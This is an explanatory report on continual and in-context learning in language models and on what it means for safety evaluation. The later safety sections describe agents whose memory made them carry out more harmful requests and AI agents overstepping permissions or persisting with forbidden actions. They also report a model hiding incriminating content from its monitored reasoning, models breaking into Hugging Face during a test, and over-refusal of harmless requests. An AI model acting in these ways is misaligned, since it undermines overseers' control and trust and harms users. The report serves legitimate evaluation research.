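The disagreement is partly about how much continual learning matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world even without it, which is compatible with Patel's view that they can't yet do whole jobs as well as people. People also disagree partly because they define the term differently. If improving through notes counts as continual learning, models already have some, but Patel means updates to the weights.

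### What Anthropic predicted for 2026

In August 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that recent research has brought weight updates closer than most people assume.

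By early December 2026, Douglas's forecast had not come true in the sense Patel means. In August, Patel still described continual learning as something to come. In October, Epoch AI agreed with the auditors of EBR-bench that notes and compaction summaries were the only plausible ways for the models it tested to learn from earlier playthroughs. Methods that write experience into weights do work, but the published results come from models with 27 billion weights or fewer, and mostly from far smaller ones.

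Learning without weight updates has come further. By October the newest models had begun to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers. That progress fits Amodei's milder statement better than a claim that the problem is solved, since the gains still depend on what a model happens to write down. Douglas's forecast about robots has held up better, though the robots that learned from a single demonstration in August did so in context, with their weights unchanged.

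## What could systems that learn well from context do?

Models can already follow a page of new rules, get slightly better at a board game with practice, and repeat a task after watching one video. Researchers, AI companies and commentators expect much more as contextual learning improves, from assistants that know a company's rules on their first day to systems that speed up AI research. Each forecast extrapolates far beyond something that researchers have shown on a small scale.

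### Working by a company's rules from the first day

Dou and colleagues expect contextual learning to turn a general model into a specialist immediately, using only a field's documents and no fine-tuning. For example, an insurer could give the model its claims manual and some past decisions, and the model would settle new claims in line with them.

This works best when the documents are short and state the rules outright. On CL-bench, models did well on written regulations, where they mostly had to find the right clause and apply it. A whole company's documents are harder, partly because they don't fit in any context window. Anthropic published a study of such a case in November 2026. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how Claude worked through about 350,000 internal documents from the software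 company Stainless. The documents totaled 420 million tokens, 420 times the context window of Claude Fable 5.1. Claude wrote a wiki of linked pages about them, refined it over many sessions, and then used it to answer 25 questions.

Claude scored 13% after two sessions of preparation and 48% after 128. Combining the wiki with a search tool raised the overall score from 54% to 61%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a report from a Chinese technology news site. The 54% was probably for search alone, in which case the finished wiki did worse than search and was mainly useful as a supplement. On documents about company mergers, however, the wiki scored 87% and search 73% on questions that required linking several sources.

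Specialisation on this scale is therefore possible, but it took 128 sessions of preparation. Lorica (2026) warns in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that a wiki also takes computing power to maintain and can grow larger than the documents it summarises. The forecast also assumes that a company's documents contain the rules its staff follow, but some documents are out of date or contradict each other, and some rules are unwritten.

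### Learning a job from corrections

When a new employee misfiles an invoice, a colleague explains the mistake, and the employee files the next one correctly. Patel expects AI to become far more useful once it can learn this way over months, though he thinks that will require updating the model's weights. Transformer adds that learning step by step is much of what makes human workers valuable, so a model with this ability could greatly speed up changes in the labour market.

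An agent with fixed weights has to save the correction in its notes and read it before the next invoice. Anthropic measured how much such notes help by running its models with and without memory on the database questions from Continual Learning Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644, as IT之家 reports. If the highest possible score is 1, memory closed about 53% of the gap to a perfect score for both models. The best system in the original study closed 25%, but that was an average over six kinds of work.

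Agents also repeat procedural mistakes, such as mishandling results that span several pages or giving an answer when the task didn't ask for one. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's software tries to stop this.

1. After each task, it extracts one to three short lessons from the record of the agent's work.
2. It merges similar lessons into guidelines and notes how many lessons each guideline combines.
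3. Before a new task, it gives the agent all the guidelines or a selection of them.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, giving DeepSeek-V3.2 a full set of 191 guidelines raised its task completion rate by 9.5 percentage points. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right number of guidelines depends on the model, and that strong models keep improving as they receive more. IBM has put the method into two of its products, but the published gain was measured on the benchmark.

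Accumulated notes don't always help. In tests with a small model, *Memory Tax* (2026) compared several ways of condensing past work with copying the most similar past records into the context. Condensing could do better on web tasks, but several methods did worse on tasks that required software tools. Notes are also useless if the agent doesn't see them. Lorica describes a system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose which six notes to show the agent before seeing the puzzle. The right rule reached the agent in only 40 of 154 cases (26%).

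Newer models seem to take better notes. After about ten thousand steps of the video game *Pokémon Red*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had filled more than 400 files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had won four badges with ten files of plans, lessons and goals. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model in other ways, so the notes can't explain the whole difference. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from the start-up Engram, better isolates the skill of using notes. Engram used reinforcement learning to train models to use a fixed set of good notes, so the knowledge stayed in the notes while the skill of using it went into the weights. This raised accuracy by 7 to 20 points on Engram's benchmarks, and the trained models outperformed frontier models that had the same notes.

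#### A test that resembles a job

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one role. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. It then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. An agent must satisfy every item on an assignment's checklist before it can start the next.

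The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 28 of the 120 tasks. It had a second attempt at each assignment it failed, with a hint about what was wrong. Across 17 systems, second attempts added a median of 5.3 points. The harness, meaning the software around the model, mattered more. The same six models averaged 28.2% in one harness and 16.8% in another.

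The median pass rate was 62.5% for the first assignment and 8.3% for all five. If every assignment were as hard as the first and earlier work gave no help, a system would finish all five about

$$0.625^5 \approx 9.5\%$$

of the time. The results therefore give no sign that experience made the later assignments easier. Experience may still have helped, because later assignments have longer checklists. The team did not run the same systems without memory, which would show how much they learned.

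All these studies cover short periods. Opus 5 spent 59 hours on all 120 tasks, or about half an hour on each. The studies show that notes can help an agent with recurring work, but the forecast is about months on the job, where a manager's corrections are rare, often vague and sometimes wrong.

### Copying one agent's notes to many

Software can copy a file of lessons to thousands of agents, whereas every new employee has to learn those lessons again. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores of notes that many agents can share. For example, a company might let all its agents read a central store but let each one write only to the store of the user it serves. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* reports that Microsoft is working on ways to turn records of agents' work into knowledge that other agents can use.

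Suppose a job has $M$ equally common kinds of problem, and an agent that meets one writes a note that solves it for everyone. After $N$ problems, the expected number of kinds with a note is

$$M\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{M}\right)^{N}\right]$$

If there are 200 kinds of problem, an agent that handles ten problems a day would have notes on about ten kinds after its first day. A hundred agents with shared notes would cover 199 kinds in the same day, and another hundred agents would add only one more. Sharing therefore spreads lessons much faster, but only lessons that a note can convey.

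One agent's notes also don't always help another. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a study in which copying notes from one model to another could make the second model perform worse than it did without notes, because the notes contained the first model's own shortcuts as well as knowledge of the task. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about work in general. Such notes are useful only if they keep what applies to other tasks, roles and models and leave out incidental details of the original situation.

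Agents that write to the same notes can also overwrite each other's work. In a contract analysis described by Lorica, agents that updated a shared table at the same time kept only 41 of 57 required facts. They kept all 57 when each contract had its own page with the terms copied word for word. Sharing notes also spreads mistakes. In another *Pokémon* experiment, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building and kept getting lost. It reached the next town only after a review between sessions corrected the notes against the original log. If other agents had been using the same notes, the error could have misled them too.

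### Teaching robots by showing

Dou and colleagues use the example of a technician who learns to repair a complex machine from manuals, diagrams, instructional videos and the sound of the fault. They want future tests to include all of these kinds of input. Robot companies are working on a narrower version, in which a robot repeats a task after a person performs it once. In August 2026 robots managed this for short tasks and for many single steps of longer ones.

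To learn a trade this way, a robot would also have to handle situations the demonstration doesn't show. A video of a mechanic replacing a pump doesn't show what to do if a bolt snaps, or why the mechanic drained the system first. The robot would have to know this from training or find it in the manual. Tests so far have mostly changed the positions of objects or replaced them with similar ones, which is much easier to handle than a broken part.

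### Finding laws in data

Dou and colleagues also hope that models will discover laws in large collections of experimental data. Models did worse on the part of CL-bench that tests this than on any other. A model applying a rule from a manual can find the answer using the text, but data alone often fit several rules. For example, the next number after 1, 2, 4 could be 8 if each number doubles, or 7 if the gaps grow by one. A scientist would look for another measurement to decide between the rules.

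In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model that suspects a rule can try a move and see what happens. The newest models score close to 100% on them. No system found the hidden pattern in the medical studies of Continual Learning Bench, though newer models may do better. But all these tests contain a planted rule, and researchers often don't know whether their data contain a simple law or whether they have measured the right things. The forecast assumes that skill at finding planted rules will carry over to these conditions.

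### Speeding up AI research

AI research involves many experiments, most of which fail, so agents that learned from earlier failures could speed it up. Google's Dream-RSI reuses the records of agents that have made thousands of attempts at a difficult problem. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, though the system improves how it works rather than building a better model. Shivam explains that the records contain each decision and its outcome, so Google can test new strategies for choosing what to try next without rerunning the agents.

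This saves computing power, but a record contains results only for things agents tried, so a strategy that would have chosen something new can't get a proper score from it. Google's method could therefore make the search more efficient, but it is less clear that it could lead agents to better ideas.

A trial that R&D World describes suggests that agents also need better ideas. Agents had six days and $3,000 to carry out their own research projects. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers competently. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers gave the papers reject or strong reject scores. The agents also had trouble using reviewers' comments, which requires learning from context. We can infer little from the trial about clearly stated problems with checkable answers, because an agent working on those doesn't have to judge whether the question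 is worth asking.

### Skills that models can't practise in bulk

Patel's objection that models need tasks they can practise in bulk applies to most of these forecasts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he calls such tasks "grindable" and argues that checkable results aren't enough. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website is easy, yet models have improved at using computers much more slowly than at programming. One reason is that if a developer sent a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would detect and block them.

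Models that practise learning from context mostly on programs, puzzles and games may be slow to learn in a court case or a new business. Outcomes there may take years, and nobody can replay events with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

AI companies are betting that the skill will carry over anyway, and they can also build replicas of real software. *Continual Learning Exam* has 19 simulated applications and suggests using them for training as well as testing. Writing it took more than 50 experts, which supports Patel's complaint that such environments take a lot of work to build. He expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can write accurate replicas itself. Those replicas would help with office software, but not with elections or lawsuits.

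#### Are models limited by what they trained on?

When three models failed to improve at the game Earthborne Rangers in July 2026, Epoch AI concluded that AI systems were still "fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the kinds of material they had trained on. It thought focused training would probably raise the scores and that companies hadn't made the game a priority.

Epoch AI reports that by October the newest models had begun to gain a few objectives from practice. Because the learning score leaves out the skill a model brings from training, these gains are evidence against the strongest version of the July conclusion, but they are still small.

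Models have also improved quickly at another card game, Slay the Spire. Within months they went from barely winning to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, according to Epoch AI. These scores don't show whether the models got better at learning a new game or had trained on more games like it. Companies spend billions of dollars on training data, which makes it increasingly hard for outsiders to know which tasks are new to a model.

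### Is context learning the key to the next leap?

Dou and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University make a larger claim than any of these forecasts. They describe context learning as a key to "the next qualitative leap in model intelligence", which they say would turn models from stores of knowledge into genuine reasoning agents. Their argument has four premises.

1. Pretraining gives a model a vast but fixed store of knowledge.
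2. Many real tasks depend on knowledge that isn't in that store.
3. Models already have the reasoning abilities to use such knowledge once their context contains it.
4. Models are still bad at learning it from context, and this is the main thing holding them back.

The first premise is true of nearly all models in use. CL-bench supports the second, since a leading model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the contexts. But the experts wrote the tasks to require the contexts, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work. In software engineering, a model can do a great deal with what it already knows. Transformer says that language models have taken over the field although they can't learn over time. Coding agents learn from context when they read a project's files before changing them, but their knowledge of programming languages and good design comes from training.

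The third premise is the weakest. On CL-bench, stronger models overlooked less of the context than weaker ones but misused it about as often. Reasoning about unfamiliar material may therefore be a skill models still have to learn, and supplying the right documents won't give it to them.

The fourth premise is hard to judge because nobody has measured how well people do on CL-bench. If learning from context were the main obstacle to professional work, systems that got much better at it should also get much better at that work. The games in ARC-AGI-3 allow a rough test, since GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on them and earlier models had scored very little. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows, Astra passed 34.2% of the tasks, only two points more than the earlier Claude Opus 5, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

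The contrast is sharper in tax work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, about 36 per assignment. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Astra passed 4.8% of its attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%.

Tax assignments also test knowledge of tax law, searching through files and accuracy over many small steps, and they are scored strictly. A model may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to contextual learning, so these results don't show that contextual learning is unimportant for such work. They do show that a model can learn small games with fixed rules and a definite goal almost perfectly and still be unreliable when it has to find out for itself which facts in a client's records matter.

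## What does it change for safety testing?

A model that can learn a company's rules from documents and corrections could also pick up abilities or behavior its developer never tested. Before a release, developers and government institutes check what a model can do, such as finding security flaws, and how it behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. These checks cover the model as it is at that time, but the same weights may then be used for months with notes, files and examples that no tester saw.

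### Abilities gained after release

If a model can become good at an unfamiliar task by practising, testers will struggle to establish before release whether it has dangerous abilities, because it might acquire them later. Epoch AI gave this as one reason to have models play the same board game repeatedly. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues make the case most fully in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They point out that current tests assume a system will behave next month as it does today, and the same way for every user. A system that learns from experience breaks both assumptions, because each copy has its own history.

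How much this matters depends on how much a model can gain from practice. In Anthropic's database experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it. If the skill had been dangerous and the developer had set the limit at 0.7, a test without memory would have cleared a model that went over the limit with practice. Practice at Earthborne Rangers helped most frontier models only slightly. A release test is still a fair guide to a model that gains so little, unless its score is already close to the limit.

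Agents may also learn dangerous material by reading it in use, even if developers left it out of the training data. The blog post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that this filtering will protect less as agents get better at learning from what they find. It notes that today's models can absorb only a limited amount this way. The Kalamang experiments fit that view, since Gemini learned vocabulary from a grammar book but showed little sign of applying the grammar. Agents may therefore regain missing facts more easily than missing skills.

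Updating a model's weights while it is in use, known as test-time training, would add to the problem. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that this could give a model a new ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or bring back behaviour that the developer had removed.

There is some disagreement about which kinds of learning can invalidate safety test results. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) treats the results for a model with frozen weights as valid until the next version, and regards the use of saved chats and retrieved documents as look-up rather than learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues also count learning within a session and from stored notes. Experiments on behavior support this broader view.

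### How experience changes conduct

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a memory of past work without changing their weights. The agents first did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. Software turned each task into a short lesson and showed the agent the three most relevant lessons before each new task. The researchers then made harmful requests and counted how many the agent carried out. As a control, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the results for harmful requests on the web.

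| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 65% | 79% | 68% |

In the control, a longer prompt alone hardly changed the rates, so the harm came from the content of the lessons. Zhao and colleagues say this is because the lessons described how to complete a task but never when to stop. More lessons made the agents less safe, and no model returned to its starting level of safety as it gained more experience.

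*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reported a larger change in a coding agent built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights. After the agent built up a memory, its refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected.

Conversation and reading can also change a model's stated views and actions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long exchange or a long text. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 24.9% of the time. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading material on the subject. The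 models' actions also shifted, though not always by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40% of its choices of action after a debate, a larger share than for its stated views.

These rates probably overstate how easily models change their answers to clear-cut questions, because two models had already disagreed on each of the safety questions. A changed answer is not misconduct in itself, since a good argument should sometimes persuade a model. The concern for testers is that a model may answer differently in a long session than in a fresh one.

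Examples in the context can also teach bad conduct directly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied small models whose context contained answers typical of an undesirable character, such as a narcissist. The models' behaviour barely changed at first, then quickly switched to match the character's and levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues explain this as a change of belief about which character fits the context, as in the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

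A model that still behaves well after a few bad examples may therefore be just short of the switch, and a short test would give no warning. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula to some of their data, and it predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. The formula could also estimate where the switch would come. This would be useful to testers if it worked on larger models, but so far the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, mostly answering yes or no to questions about themselves.

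### Testing a system that changes

The easiest response is to give a model, before release, what it might otherwise take months to learn. Testers can supply expert notes and reference documents, fill the context with long records of earlier work, and allow many attempts. Epoch AI gave models its strategy guides for Earthborne Rangers, and the more specific guide helped more. The results depend on the quality of the material, because a weak guide will make a model look safer than it is.

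Pacchiardi and colleagues propose something more thorough.

1. Evaluators run many copies of a system through long series of sessions, with scripted tasks, simulated users who react to its answers, or tasks that the system chooses itself.
2. At intervals they pause the learning and test the system's abilities and conduct.
3. They use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a released copy will change, given its experience so far.

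With 50 simulated users and ten pauses for each, evaluators would run the whole set of tests 500 times instead of once. The *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), a talk at a conference on lifelong learning, argued that current tests already cost too much to repeat continually. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs and the pace of releases are already straining evaluators. Long tests also carry risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

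More money would not remove every obstacle. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare a learning system to the weather, where tiny differences can grow until forecasts fail. A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the testers never see. Although one bad run proves that a bad pattern exists, testers cannot rule one out with any number of good runs. If one history in a thousand led to harm, 100 simulated histories would miss it about 90% of the time. Simulated histories may also be unrealistic, because it is hard to invent the chain of connected events that months of real work leave in an agent's memory.

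For models that update their weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what a model learns and retesting it if it drifts too far from the version evaluators examined. It also warns that such a model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. If a model's weights are frozen, evaluators can avoid this by discarding the session and any notes from it.

### What developers have published

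Developers use safety frameworks to set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its explanation of how its tests allow for improvements made after training. The reviewers praised the developer for considering that automated AI research might bring unexpected improvements, but wanted more detail on how its tests accounted for them.

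OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, addresses prolonged use in an appendix added in late September. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle recurring work across email, text messages and Slack.

| What the test varied | Result |
|---|---|
| The deadline, from four minutes to one simulated year | Astra persisted with a forbidden action in 17.2% of runs at four minutes and 15.0% at one year |
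| 500 incoming emails, a third of them attacks | No attack succeeded in 100 runs |
| Permissions or scope, changed partway through a task | 45 of 49 runs passed, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission |
| Five or ten related tasks between a first and a last one | Testers flagged 8.6% of samples with five and 19.7% with ten |

The first test is less relevant than it sounds, because a model given a deadline one year away does not gain a year of experience. OpenAI also notes that Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks in that setting, so the lower rate may reflect less effort.

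The last test comes closest to showing how accumulated work affects an agent's behavior. Users often did not announce a change, so the agent had to infer what it was allowed to do from business records and earlier decisions. The flagged violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. OpenAI observed a violation rate of 8.6% over seven tasks and 19.7% over twelve. Longer sequences offer more chances to go wrong, but if the risk per task were constant, the rate over twelve tasks would be only about 14%. The difference may be chance, or the agent may have become less careful as its history grew.

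Together, the results of the last two tests resemble those on CL-bench, where models did best with rules that the text stated outright. OpenAI rates dots for dangerous abilities by reusing Astra's existing ratings, which are High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity.

### Readable and opaque memory

Notes, playbooks and compaction summaries are text, unlike weight updates, so a person or a monitoring program can read what an agent has kept. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a safety benefit, because a monitor could check an agent's stored knowledge as well as its actions. A filter could also block harmful material when an agent tries to save it.

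Outsiders, including ARC Prize, cannot see what is in the preserved reasoning state that brought GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. In games that Astra solved both with this state and with notes alone, it was 3.66 times as fast with the state and used 49% fewer tokens. A developer that allowed only readable notes would have a slower and weaker product, and if the gap is large, competition will push developers towards the opaque state.

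Part of this conflict is about access. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning, so it can probably read much of what ARC Prize could not. Giving outside evaluators the same access would let them inspect the reasoning without weakening the model. That access would not help with weight changes, which the developer can't reliably read either.

Even readable text can mislead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning contains and less likely to include incriminating information there. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, every lesson in the agents' memory was harmless on its own, so a reader who checked them one by one would have approved them all. Inspectors would also have to test how the agent behaves with all the lessons in memory.

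### Undoing and correcting what a model has learned

Anyone can end a session or delete a harmful note, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that there is no known way to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since. What a model learns from safety training is stored in the same weights, so further learning could erode it.

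Changes to a model's weights can also affect its other behavior in unexpected ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began mentioning goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. More seriously, they cite research in which fine-tuning models on one narrow kind of misconduct made them misbehave in other situations.

Text has a drawback too, because deleting a bad conclusion from a shared memory doesn't remove the copies other agents have already made.

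The same channel can carry rules and corrections. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store records of refusing harmful requests, the agents became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI had more success with an explicit policy on when dots must ask for confirmation. After testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information, OpenAI revised the policy, which mitigated the problems in the situations they retested. But in the test with chained tasks, the agent overstepped its authority in about a fifth of the longer sequences, even though a confirmation policy was in force.
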